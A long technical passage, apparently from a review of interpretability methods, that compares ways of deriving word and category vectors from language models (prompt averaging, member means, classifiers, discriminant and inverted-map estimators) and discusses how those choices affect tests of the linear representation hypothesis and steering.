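With enough sentences, the averages beat word2vec on all four lists. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) also found that averaging BERT's vectors for a word gives a good vector for the word as a whole. Other papers train the word's vector instead of taking a simple average, as in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021).

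A good average vector can still describe any single occurrence of a word poorly. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), one static vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. The averages do well on the similarity tests because those tests concern only the word in general.

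### Words with several senses

Averaging over natural sentences assumes that the word has one concept part. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports evidence that a word's vectors form separate clusters for its different senses. Their average falls between the clusters and may not correspond to any sense.

Suppose a word has two senses with orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the first accounts for a share p of its occurrences. The cosine between the average and the first sense is

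p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.5, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each sense. At p = 0.9, it has a cosine of 0.99 with the common sense and 0.11 with the rare one. An average for "real" over ordinary English text will therefore represent the adjective almost exclusively. Averaging over more sentences doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, measured how much mixing nouns and verbs hurts word vectors. They trained static vectors on English Wikipedia, once with a single vector per word and once with a separate vector for each part of speech, such as "run" the verb and "run" the noun. On SimVerb-3500, a list of verb pairs, the separate vectors scored 0.029 and 0.024 higher in the two 300-dimensional versions of the experiment. Averaging each word's separate vectors, weighted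 by frequency, reduced the gain to at most 0.001. On a list of mixed word pairs, the averages did worse than vectors trained without separating parts of speech. These are word2vec-style vectors rather than hidden states, so the size of the loss may not carry over to language models.

With templates, the researcher can choose the sense by putting a suitable phrase before the word. With natural sentences, the simplest solution is to sort them by sense before averaging. If there are too many to sort by hand, the researcher can group the word's vectors with a clustering algorithm and average within each group. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) cites work by Amrami and Goldberg that clustered BERT-based vectors to discover a word's senses. The groups need checking, since they may reflect topic or sentence type rather than sense.

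### How many prompts suffice

*Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) compared using 10 contexts per word with using 100, testing BERT models for six languages on five kinds of task. Ten contexts did better than the word by itself, and 100 did consistently but only marginally better than 10. In some tasks, context barely mattered. For example, in matching English words with their Finnish translations, the score rose from 0.486 for isolated words to 0.503 with 10 contexts, where 1 would be perfect.

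This seems to conflict with the table above, where scores rise considerably between about five and 50 contexts per word and, on SimVerb-3500, keep rising after that. The choice of layers probably explains part of the difference. Vulić and colleagues often averaged over several layers, including the early ones, where a word's vector varies less between contexts. Bommasani and colleagues found that later layers need more contexts, which they attribute to vectors varying more between contexts in those layers.

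The variety of the prompts matters as much as their number. If the noise in any two prompts has a correlation of ρ, averaging over k prompts reduces its length not to 1/√k but to

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.2, averaging over ten prompts reduces the noise to 53% of its original length and 100 prompts to 46%. Adding more prompts can't bring it below 45%. If the noise were independent across prompts, ten would reduce it to 32%. A few templates that differ in topic, grammar and format are therefore more useful than a long list of paraphrases.

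### Split-half agreement

The figures for BERT may not apply to a newer model, and the right number of prompts also depends on the layer and the words. A researcher can measure it directly with split-half agreement, by dividing the prompts into two halves, computing every concept's vector separately from each half, and taking the cosine r between each concept's two vectors.

Each half should have its own baseline subtracted before the two are compared. Otherwise, a shared template part can produce high agreement even if the vectors contain nothing about the concept. For example, if the template part has length 3 and each half has independent noise of length 1, the cosine would be about 0.9.

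If the noise is independent between halves, r also gives an estimate of how close the average over all the prompts is to the true concept part:

cosine with the concept part ≈ √(2r / (1 + r))

For example, if ten prompts give r = 0.5, their average has a cosine of about 0.82 with the concept part. Under the same assumptions, about 50 prompts would raise this to 0.95. The concept part is whatever stays constant across the prompts after the baseline is removed, so the estimated cosine will be too high if the prompts are all alike.

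A random split doesn't reveal this problem, because both halves contain the same kinds of prompt. A stricter test puts all the questions in one half and all the statements in the other, or divides the prompts by language. If agreement is high with a random split but low with a split by format, the vectors depend on the format, and adding more prompts of the same kinds won't help.

Researchers can also check whether each concept's vector from one half is closer to its own vector from the other half than to any other concept's. A cosine of 0.6 between a concept's two vectors may be enough to tell "justice" from "bicycles" but not "crocodile" from "alligator". Words with several senses need separate treatment, because two random halves of a corpus will contain roughly the same mixture of senses. The resulting vectors can be almost identical yet represent none of those senses.

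## From category members to a vector for the category

The methods described so far give a vector for a single word or name. To get a vector for "is a mammal", a researcher has to combine the vectors of many words or work from the label "mammal".

### Five estimators

In the table, μ_C is the mean of the members' vectors, μ_N is the mean of a set of non-members' vectors, and Σ_C is the members' covariance matrix, which describes how much the members vary in each direction.

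| Estimator | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Label's own vector | v = v("mammal") | The word "mammal" has the vector that its members share |
| Member mean | v = μ_C | Whatever the members share belongs to the category |
| Difference of means | v = μ_C − μ_N | Members and non-members differ on average only in the category |
| Classifier weights | v = w, from a trained linear classifier | The non-members in the training data are the ones that matter |
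| Discriminant estimator | v = (u · μ_C) u, where u = Σ_C⁻¹μ_C / ‖Σ_C⁻¹μ_C‖ | Every member has the property to the same degree |

Using the vector for the label "mammal" requires no list of members, but people seldom say "mammal" where they could say "dog", so the two words may have very different vectors. Averaging the members' vectors avoids this problem, but the mean also includes whatever the names of mammals share with most other words, such as being nouns.

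Subtracting the mean of some non-members removes those shared parts. The result depends on which words are subtracted, as with the baselines used in prompt averaging. If the non-members are tools and vehicles, the difference contains both an "animal" component and a "mammal" component. If they are birds, "animal" cancels and the difference runs from "bird" to "mammal". Both vectors are legitimate, and which one to use depends on the question being studied.

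A linear classifier also needs non-members. Logistic regression, the usual choice, finds the weights w that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log σ(w · hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w · hᵢ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector of example i, yᵢ is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a probability. The last term penalises long weight vectors. Unlike the difference of means, the classifier gives less weight to directions in which both groups vary a lot. The length of w has no useful meaning. If some w separates the two groups perfectly, doubling it reduces the first term, so only the penalty λ stops it from growing. Researchers therefore usually scale w to length 1 to keep only its direction.

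### A vector with a length

The discriminant estimator comes from Park and colleagues, who derive it from what a category vector should do to the model's output. Let ℓ be the vector for "mammal" and g(y) the whitened unembedding row of token y. Adding ℓ to the final hidden state, in the matching coordinates, changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat))

Making the output more mammal-like shouldn't favour dogs over cats, so this change must be zero. The same holds for any two members and for any two non-members, such as "car" and "chair". The change must be positive between a member and a non-member. All members therefore have the same dot product with ℓ, and all non-members share a lower one.

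The zero point of the rows is arbitrary, so one can move it to make the non-members' value 0. Every member then has the same projection b onto the unit vector in the direction of ℓ. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ to b, which gives the vector a natural length.

Park and colleagues prove that the difference between two category vectors, such as "bird minus mammal", represents the contrast between the categories. This result requires each vector to have a specific length, because directions alone don't define the difference. Doubling the length of the "bird" vector, for example, changes the direction of "bird minus mammal". Their later theorem on hierarchy also depends on these lengths.

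They expect a trained model to satisfy the conditions only approximately. The members' projections should cluster around b and the non-members' around 0, with a spread that is small compared with b. They estimate a vector with this property using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. Among vectors that give the members the same average projection, the one in the direction Σ_C⁻¹μ_C gives the least spread around that average. Multiplying the unit vector u in this direction by u · μ_C then sets its length to the members' average projection onto u.

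A two-dimensional example shows how the discriminant estimator differs from the member mean. Suppose the first coordinate represents "mammal", and the members average 2 on it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second represents how common a word is. The members average 1 on it, because the list leans towards familiar animals, with a standard deviation of 2. The member mean is (2, 1), which is partly a vector for common words. The discriminant estimator gives about (2.03, 0.06), because it gives less weight to the coordinate on which the members vary more. The members' projections onto the mean have a standard deviation of 45% of their average, compared with 25% for their projections onto the discriminant vector.

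The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. Gemma-2B's rows have 2,048 entries, but a category may have only 50 words, which show no variation in most directions. Park and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity matrix tends to get more weight when there are fewer words. If it had all the weight, Σ_C⁻¹μ_C would point in the same direction as μ_C. For small categories, shrinkage therefore brings the discriminant estimator closer to the direction of the member mean.

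The formula doesn't include non-members, which affect the result only through the whitening step, where the average row of the whole vocabulary is set to zero. Treating non-members as zero is a good approximation for narrow categories. If a category makes up a share p of the vocabulary, subtracting the average leaves its members at (1 − p)b and everything else at −pb, so the approximation is less accurate for the broadest categories in WordNet.

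### Do unseen members project as predicted?

For each WordNet synset that passed their filter, Park and colleagues estimated the vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. They projected each word's row onto the vector and divided by the vector's squared length. Under their theory, the result should be 1 for members and 0 for other words.

In Gemma-2B, the held-out members averaged close to 1 for most noun synsets, and random words averaged close to 0. In a control that shuffled the rows, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out average fell to about 0. Results for Llama-3-8B were largely similar. The average for the words used to estimate the vector is not evidence either way, because it is exactly 1 by construction, even with shuffled rows.

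The result is good evidence that members of a category share a direction that random words lack. It's weaker evidence that the direction generalizes to unseen animals, because the word lists contain several forms of each noun. If "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" are all in the vocabulary and the split treats them as separate words, there is about a 97% chance that when one form is held out, at least one of the other three is in the training set. The vector could do well on "dogs" because it was fitted to "dog". Keeping all forms of a noun on the same side of the split would test for this, but shuffling doesn't, because it also destroys the similarity between the forms.

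Random words are also an easy comparison. Few of the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary name animals, so an average projection near 0 for random words doesn't show that the "mammal" vector excludes birds and fish. The theory predicts that "sparrow" should project to 0 on it, just like "chair". Park and colleagues plot comparisons between sibling categories for a few kinds of animals, using word lists generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand, and the plots fit the prediction. But their large test across hundreds of synsets doesn't include this comparison. A stricter version would use members of sibling categories as the non-members.

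One can also compute Σ_C⁻¹μ_C from middle-layer hidden states, but the argument for interpreting the resulting vector and its length applies only to the final layer.

### Working backwards from the label

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues work in the intermediate layers and include multi-token names. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, works out what a member's vector would have to be for the model to produce the category's label, rather than averaging the members' vectors. It builds on *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), which derived vectors for relations in a similar way.

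For the relation between "Osaka" and its parent "Japan" in Llama 3.1 8B, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt with five worked examples, followed by the item "Osaka" and a choice of parents.
2. Take the child's vector s from the last token of "Osaka" at layer 12, and the parent's vector o as the mean over the tokens of "Japan" at layer 21.
3. Approximate the model's computation from s to o by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W is the average, over eight examples, of the Jacobian, which records how much each entry of o changes when one slightly changes each entry of s.
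4. Invert the map, so that a parent's vector gives a child's vector: W†(o − b). The pseudo-inverse W† keeps only the 160 strongest directions of W, because inverting the weak ones would mostly amplify noise.
5. Average the results over all examples with the same parent and scale the average to length 1.

The result is a vector such as "part-of:Japan", which serves as a prototype for places in Japan. Sakata and colleagues learn a separate map for each kind of data and each level of the hierarchy, so one map goes from cities to countries and another from countries to regions.

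The map can be used for a category even if none of its members were in the training data. Sakata and colleagues trained the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. By contrast, a member mean for "Japan" can't be computed from European cities, and a classifier can't learn a label that never appears in its training data.

However, "soccer player" and "tennis player" share a token, so the means over their tokens may be similar partly for that reason. The inverted map can pass this similarity on to the category vectors, so some of the apparent closeness of categories within "athlete" could come from their names.

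### Accuracy and steering

Sakata and colleagues tested the vectors on locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. For accuracy, they compared each child's hidden state with every parent's vector and counted how often the largest dot product belonged to the right parent. For steering, they changed the hidden state at the child's last token in every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

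v_old is the vector of the current parent, v_new is the vector of the intended parent, and β sets the strength of the edit. An edit counted as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. For example, editing changed the parent of the city Silvassa from India to Japan and that of Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but it failed to change LeBron James's parent to tennis player.

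They compared their method with member averaging and with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy:

| Domain | Accuracy: member mean | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: inverted map | Steering: member mean | Steering: SVM | Steering: inverted map |
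|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The inverted map beats both other methods in every domain, in both accuracy and steering, often by a wide margin. A researcher who saw only the member mean's results might conclude that the model has hardly any usable direction for categories of people.

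The steering scores depend heavily on the prompt, though. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with statements of the form "[child] is a [parent]", the member mean's steering score rose from 0.10 to 0.70 for persons and from 0.07 to 0.54 for organizations. The inverted map also improved, to 0.92 and 0.87, and stayed ahead. In the larger Qwen3 14B, the member mean steered better than the inverted map on locations (0.79 against 0.71) and organisms (0.54 against 0.47) with the statement prompts. It was also slightly ahead in both domains with the multiple-choice prompts.

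The accuracy gap is more stable across prompts and models. It was smaller in Chanin and colleagues' earlier experiments on Llama-2-7b, where accuracy was 0.81 for the inverted map, 0.73 for the SVM and 0.70 for the member mean. The corresponding steering scores were 0.78, 0.69 and 0.55. They used 20 training examples per relation, compared with eight in the later work, and the extra examples may have helped the baselines.

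### How fair is the comparison?

Before the main experiments, Sakata and colleagues kept only the items whose parent the model chose correctly in a multiple-choice test. This filter suits a study of how a model represents what it has learned, but it removes many items in some domains. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 25,037 of 27,971 items at the lowest level of the location hierarchy, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. The scores therefore describe items the model can already classify, not arbitrary names. Some items it can't classify will still have passed the filter, because a guess among five options is right one time in five.

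Sakata and colleagues also chose the two layers and the number of directions by searching for the best average of accuracy and steering. Reporting the best of many settings inflates scores somewhat unless the search uses separate data. The search may also have favoured the inverted map, because the best child layer for that method may not be the best for a member mean.

The SVM had an advantage in the other direction. Since it can't predict unseen labels, Sakata and colleagues included part of the test data in its training. It still lost in all five domains with Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the result for the inverted map more convincing. (With Qwen3 14B, the two methods were nearly equal on the accuracy for organizations, at 0.85 and 0.84.)

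A more serious concern is that the member-mean baseline averages hidden states without subtracting their common component. This component is usually large and can interfere with the accuracy test. Suppose it has length 10 and each category also has its own component of length 1. Category A's mean contains only these two parts, while category B has few members, and their individual features leave noise of length 3 in its mean. After both means are scaled to length 1, a typical member of B has a dot product of 9.95 with A and only 9.63 with B, so the test assigns it to A. If the common component is subtracted first, the dot products are 0 and 0.32, and the test correctly assigns the member to B.

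The inverted map includes a similar correction, because it subtracts b and keeps only 160 directions. The table therefore compares a method that removes much of the shared material with one that removes none. Subtracting the overall average from the member mean would make the comparison fairer and would take almost no computation.

The accuracy of the baseline, the member mean, also varies a lot with the choice of training examples. In their detailed results for all four models, Sakata and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.53 for it on persons, rather than 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across five random draws. The inverted map's standard deviation is 0.03, so part of its advantage may be that it gives a stable estimate from very few examples.

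### A subspace for each domain

Sakata and colleagues varied the number of directions in the pseudo-inverse and found that scores peaked at about 150 to 250, in models whose hidden states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000 entries. They conclude that information about hierarchy is concentrated in a subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions. This is only a rough guide to the subspace's true dimension, because adding directions adds noise as well as information, and scores peak where the noise starts to outweigh the gain. More training examples might move the peak.

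They then trained the map on one domain and tested it on another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering worked best within a single domain and almost never worked for some pairs of domains.

To compare the subspaces directly, they took the r main input directions of each map as the columns of a matrix V and computed

overlap(A, B) = (1/r) ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1. Two random subspaces of 160 dimensions in a space of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.04. The overlap consistently decreased between domains, which supports the conclusion that the subspaces are largely domain-specific.

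Sakata and colleagues also report that the category vectors form similar shapes in different domains. They compared the shapes using persistent homology, which involves growing a ball around each point and recording when the balls merge into clusters or form loops. The resulting descriptions differed by an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchical domains, and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

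This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. The category vectors were passed through an inverted map, averaged and scaled to length 1, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the hidden states. This processing could have made the category vectors resemble one another. Applying the same steps to groups of unrelated words would show how much of the similarity comes from the processing.

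### What skews a member mean

The mean of the members' vectors represents the members on the list, which may not be a fair sample of the category. Researchers and language models both tend to choose familiar examples. Sakata and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest people and organizations, and kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public database. The resulting vector for "scientist" may partly represent fame.

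Uneven coverage of a category's branches also skews the mean. If 40 of the 100 mammals on a list are dog breeds, the mean contains 40% of any component the dogs share. Averaging within each branch first, and then across branches, reduces this skew. If dogs were one of ten branches, they would contribute only a tenth of the mean.

The discriminant estimator corrects some of these biases but can make others worse. In the earlier example, it gave less weight to how common a word is because the members varied widely in that respect. Suppose instead that the list contains only common animals, so that the members still average 1 on this coordinate but have a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimator then gives more weight to how common a word is than to the "mammal" coordinate. Its cosine with the true "mammal" direction falls to 0.45, while the member mean's stays at 0.89. Shrinkage would reduce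 this effect but not remove its cause.

A category vector estimated from single-token words may partly represent being a common word, because nearly all such words are common and short. A researcher using hidden states can check for this by projecting multi-token members and held-out single-token members onto the vector. If the multi-token members project much lower, the vector may have this problem, although the gap could also occur because the model combines the tokens of longer names poorly.

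Words with several senses also dilute the vector. Park and colleagues count a word as a member if any of its senses falls under the synset. "Seal", "bat" and "kid" all have a mammal sense in WordNet, but a "seal" can also close an envelope, and a "kid" is usually a child. If the vectors of a fifth of the members mostly represent another sense, the shared "mammal" component of the mean loses up to a fifth of its length. These words also make the discriminant estimator less accurate, because they increase the spread along the direction it estimates. With hidden states, a prefix such as "At the zoo we saw a" can help bring out the mammal sense.

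The number of members sets a limit even if the list is unbiased. Suppose that, after subtracting the overall average, two members of a category have an average cosine of r. If the rest of each member's vector is independent of the others, the means of two separate samples of k members have an expected cosine of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Members in each sample | Cosine between the two means, if r = 0.2 |
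|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

Two researchers who each average a different set of eight mammals could get vectors about 48° apart, even with the same model, layer and prompts. Comparing categories of very different sizes is also risky because the smaller category's vector contains more noise.

### How far the vector moves with the sample

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, measured this kind of variation for classifier weights. They used 16 concepts, such as "bird", "town" and "motor race", in four groups. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 texts about it and 5,000 that weren't. They represented each text by the hidden state at its last token in Llama-2 chat models (7B and 13B) and Gemma-7B, mostly using the second-to-last layer.

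They then drew 1,000 texts of each kind at random, trained a logistic regression classifier, and repeated this 1,000 times. The cosines between the resulting vectors for a concept mostly ranged from 0.8 to 0.9, or angles of about 37° to 26°. That is a lot of variation for vectors based on 2,000 examples each. A cosine of 0.85 between two different concepts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar two estimates of the same concept are.

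Independent studies would probably differ more. All 1,000 samples came from the same pool, so any two shared some texts, and one model had written the whole pool. Resampling can't show what would happen if another model wrote the texts or if the researcher chose different non-members.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the single vector with a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread they estimate from the 1,000 vectors. Their reason is that a concept may have several facets and occupy a subspace. But random sampling would produce a spread even if the concept were a single exact direction. The distribution describes how uncertain the estimate is, and more data per classifier should make it narrower. In their classification tests, vectors drawn from near the centre did as well as the original ones or better, as one would expect if the centre is a less noisy estimate.

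They also tried to make Llama-2-7B chat write joyful film reviews when asked for angry ones, and had GPT-4o rate the results. At its best strength, the difference of means reached a joyfulness score of 1.80. A single classifier trained on all the data reached 3.02. The average of vectors drawn from within one standard deviation of the centre reached 2.98 and produced more fluent text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distribution gives more robust vectors.

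The small differences between these scores are hard to trust. Zhao and colleagues also averaged vectors drawn from within two, three, four and five standard deviations, and the best scores ranged from 2.46 to 2.72. If each average covers about 1,000 vectors, as elsewhere in the study, all five should be almost identical, with cosines above 0.99, because they have the same centre. The variation between 2.46 and 2.98 is therefore probably noise in the generated texts and their ratings. The difference of means scored well below this range, so its disadvantage is more likely to be real, at least for this one concept and model.

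A researcher can measure how much a category vector depends on the choice of members by resampling the members with replacement and recomputing the vector each time. All forms of a word should be sampled as a group, and so should closely related members such as breeds of dog, or the sampled items will look more independent than they are. If the conclusion changes from one sample to the next, it depends on which members happened to be on the list.

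## How the choice changes tests of linearity

Linearity can mean shared differences between words, readability or control, and no way of deriving a concept vector tests all three equally well. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about linearity because they derived their vectors differently.

### Matching the recipe to the claim

Unembedding rows test the geometry of the model's outputs, where the softmax formula links differences between words to both reading and steering. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this gap. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), which develops a geometry for probing and steering at the output, also leaves the intermediate layers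 to future work. A study that cites these theorems to justify a probe at layer 15 is therefore applying them to a layer they don't cover.

With vectors from hidden states, researchers can test at any layer whether a concept is readable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues call the first a claim about the formation of a representation and the second a claim about its use. Tests on pooled vectors, including Agarwal's comparison of pooling methods, mostly address formation. The mean of several tokens' hidden states may never occur at any one position in the model, so a probe that works on the mean doesn't show that a later layer could read the concept from one position.

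How well a linear probe can read a concept also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

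A test of control should use a vector computed at the layer where the researcher adds it, because the same direction may mean something else at another layer. Sakata and colleagues computed each category vector for one layer and added it at every layer, which may explain some of their weak steering results. Steering can also expose a fault that a probe would miss. For example, when Opiełka and colleagues averaged over multiple-choice prompts, their function vector for "antonym" mainly made the model produce an opening bracket.

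### Analogies with and without a lens

The analogy study by Feucht and colleagues shows how much the method of deriving a word's vector can affect claims about differences between words. For Athens − Greece + China, the answer counted as correct if "Beijing" was the nearest of all the words in that task. Every vector came from a word's last token at the same layer of Llama-2-7b.

They ran the test on the raw vectors and on vectors multiplied by a matrix they call a lens, which they built from the weights of attention heads. A head decides which positions to read from, then applies two matrices to what it finds there. V compresses the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and O expands the result back to 4,096. The product OV therefore determines what the head copies from a word. The lens adds up these products for a set of 80 heads:

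L = Σ O V

Multiplying the vector for "Athens" by L gives roughly what the 80 heads would copy if they all attended to that word. (The match is only rough because the heads come from different layers.)

The heads came from an earlier experiment. Feucht explains it with the word "cardinals", which is split into the tokens "card" and "inals". The researchers ran a text in which the word was about to be repeated, and copied the output of one head at a time into an unrelated prompt. Heads that raised the probability of "card" as the next token copy tokens, and are used for the token lens. Heads that raised the probability of "inals" one position later seem to copy the whole word, and are used for the concept lens.

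| Task | Example | Raw vectors | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | 47% | 80% (concept) |
| Present participles | code, coding | about 30% | about 80% (token) |

The raw score for capitals is the best that Feucht and colleagues got at any layer, so choosing another layer wouldn't have closed the gap. With the concept lens, the arithmetic did as well as the model does when its prompt includes five worked examples.

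The concept lens generally worked better for relations in meaning, and the token lens for changes in spelling. Noun plurals worked with both lenses, but verb forms such as "search" and "searches" worked only with the token lens, possibly because these forms differ in grammatical agreement rather than meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat a baseline that summed the matrices of all the heads.

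Some tasks can't work with any lens. An antonym task, for example, requires "possible" minus "impossible" to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Asking for a word's first letter has a similar problem, because many words share the same answer. A low score on these tasks doesn't measure how well the model represents the relation.

### What a low analogy score means

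Even an analogy that can work in principle may fail the test if its two differences are only weakly aligned. Let x be the difference Athens − Greece and x′ the difference Beijing − China. Adding x to China gives China + x, while "Beijing" is at China + x′. The result is therefore ‖x − x′‖ away from "Beijing" and ‖x‖ away from "China". If the two differences are equally long, the result is closer to "Beijing" than to "China" only if the cosine between them is above 0.5.

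Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so country–capital differences with a typical cosine of 0.3 would be strong evidence of a shared direction. Yet most of the analogies would fail because the nearest word would be an input word, such as "China". Feucht and colleagues found that when analogies for participles failed, the answer was often one of the input words. Researchers who use the word2vec test usually exclude input words from the possible answers, which makes the test easier to pass.

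A lens can raise the score by shrinking the parts of the difference vectors that are specific to each pair. Suppose every difference is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a pair-specific vector of length 1.5, and all these vectors are orthogonal. The cosine between two differences is then 1/(1 + 1.5²) = 0.31. If a lens halves the pair-specific vectors, the cosine rises to 0.64 and the analogies start to work. The raw score was low because the vectors contained other information besides the common direction.

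Results also depend on the choice of test words. GloVe, another method that gives each word one fixed vector, reportedly scored 75% on one set of analogies, but Lee and colleagues note that it scored below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

A lens needs its own control, because a researcher who tries enough matrices will eventually find one that improves the score. The concept lens holds up fairly well. Feucht and colleagues selected its heads using a copying experiment, not for their performance on analogies. The two lenses also help with different tasks, whereas a matrix that simply made every analogy easier would help with all of them. A lens that preserved only the distinction between countries and cities would rule out half the possible answers, which would double the success rate of guessing but leave it far below 80%.

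The baseline that sums all the heads is a weaker control because it contains 1,024 heads rather than 80. Many random draws of 80 heads would be a closer match. Repeating the study on other models would also help, since the results and code from Feucht and colleagues cover only Llama-2-7b.

The lens has full rank, so it rescales and mixes directions without discarding any. Despite the paper's title, it therefore isn't a true projection, as Feucht accepts. Keeping only its 256 strongest directions left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the analogies need no more than that.

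The lens is a full-rank matrix and can be inverted, so Athens − Greece exactly equals Beijing − China after the lens if and only if it did before. When the match is inexact, the lens can change the distances between points and therefore which word is nearest. The 47% and 80% scores describe the same vectors measured in two ways.

### Which changes leave the claim true

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about linearity is incomplete until it specifies which transformations of the space leave it true. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. Choosing a group amounts to deciding which changes merely redescribe the same representation. Their paper compares three:

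| Allowed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift (affine) | Parallel differences, rank, whether a flat boundary separates two sets of words |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, plus a shift (similarity) | Also the angles between differences, and which word is nearest |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift (isometry) | Also lengths, and so the strength of a steering vector |

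To see how this applies to cosine similarity and whitening, suppose four words have these two-dimensional vectors: "king" (0, 0), "queen" (3, 1), *roi* (2, 2) and *reine* (5, 3). The male-to-female difference is (3, 1) in both languages, and the English-to-French difference is (2, 2) for both sexes. The covariance matrix of the four points has 3.25 and 1.25 on its diagonal and 1.75 off it. Whitening with this matrix turns the parallelogram formed by the words into a square.

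| Measurement | Raw | Mean subtracted | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of "queen" and *roi* | 0.89 | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine of male-to-female and English-to-French | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| "Queen" − "king" equals *reine* − *roi* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A straight line separates French from English | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claims in the last two rows hold in all three versions. The cosine of two words depends on where the zero point is, and the cosine of two differences depends on whether the researcher whitened the space. Whether two concepts are orthogonal therefore depends on the chosen coordinates as well as the vectors.

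The zero in the last column arises because whitening turns any parallelogram into a square when the covariance is computed from its four corners. Every combination of the two concepts occurs once in this word list, so the concepts are uncorrelated, and whitening makes uncorrelated differences perpendicular. In such a case, the right angle shows only that the list was balanced.

Yao and colleagues connect this to the dispute over the causal inner product. Golechha and colleagues object that near-orthogonality is common in high-dimensional spaces and that whitening can induce it. Their objection is weaker against Park and colleagues than against the example, because Park and colleagues whitened with the whole vocabulary rather than with the word pairs under test. Even so, orthogonality alone is poor evidence. The connection between English-to-French and French-to-German that appeared after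 whitening is more informative, since a tendency towards right angles wouldn't produce it.

A researcher could trivially meet the requirement by allowing no changes, so Yao and colleagues ask for the largest group of changes under which the claim holds. But a claim that holds under more changes isn't necessarily more informative. Every affine change preserves rank, but the rank test for frames was uninformative because almost any string of tokens would pass it.

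The model's architecture also determines some of the allowed changes. In ordinary dot-product attention, a head compares vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change anything the model computes. It does change the cosines between keys, so those cosines can't be a property of what the model computes. This transformation leaves the hidden states alone, so it is no objection to comparing them by cosine. The concept lens is also unaffected by this kind of change, because changing the internal coordinates of V and O in opposite ways leaves their product the same.

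Yao and colleagues accept that researchers study one trained model and that its angles are a fact about that model. But they say anyone who wants to generalise from those angles must show that they remain stable across training runs.

### Vectors that detect but don't steer

Probes and steering vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates. If the change multiplies the hidden states by A, it also multiplies the difference between two states by A, but a probe must be multiplied by A^(−⊤) to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule turns probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible A. The conversion requires an inner product, and the causal inner product provides one at the output. In the middle layers, researchers often add the probe's weights directly to the hidden state, because the two have the same number of entries.

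Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state equals a statement's truth value (+1 or −1) plus its length, and another equals only its length. The ideal probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the length and leaves the truth value. But true and false statements differ on average by (2, 0). The probe is a poor steering vector because adding its weights to the hidden state also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth, and later layers may process the result as a shorter statement.

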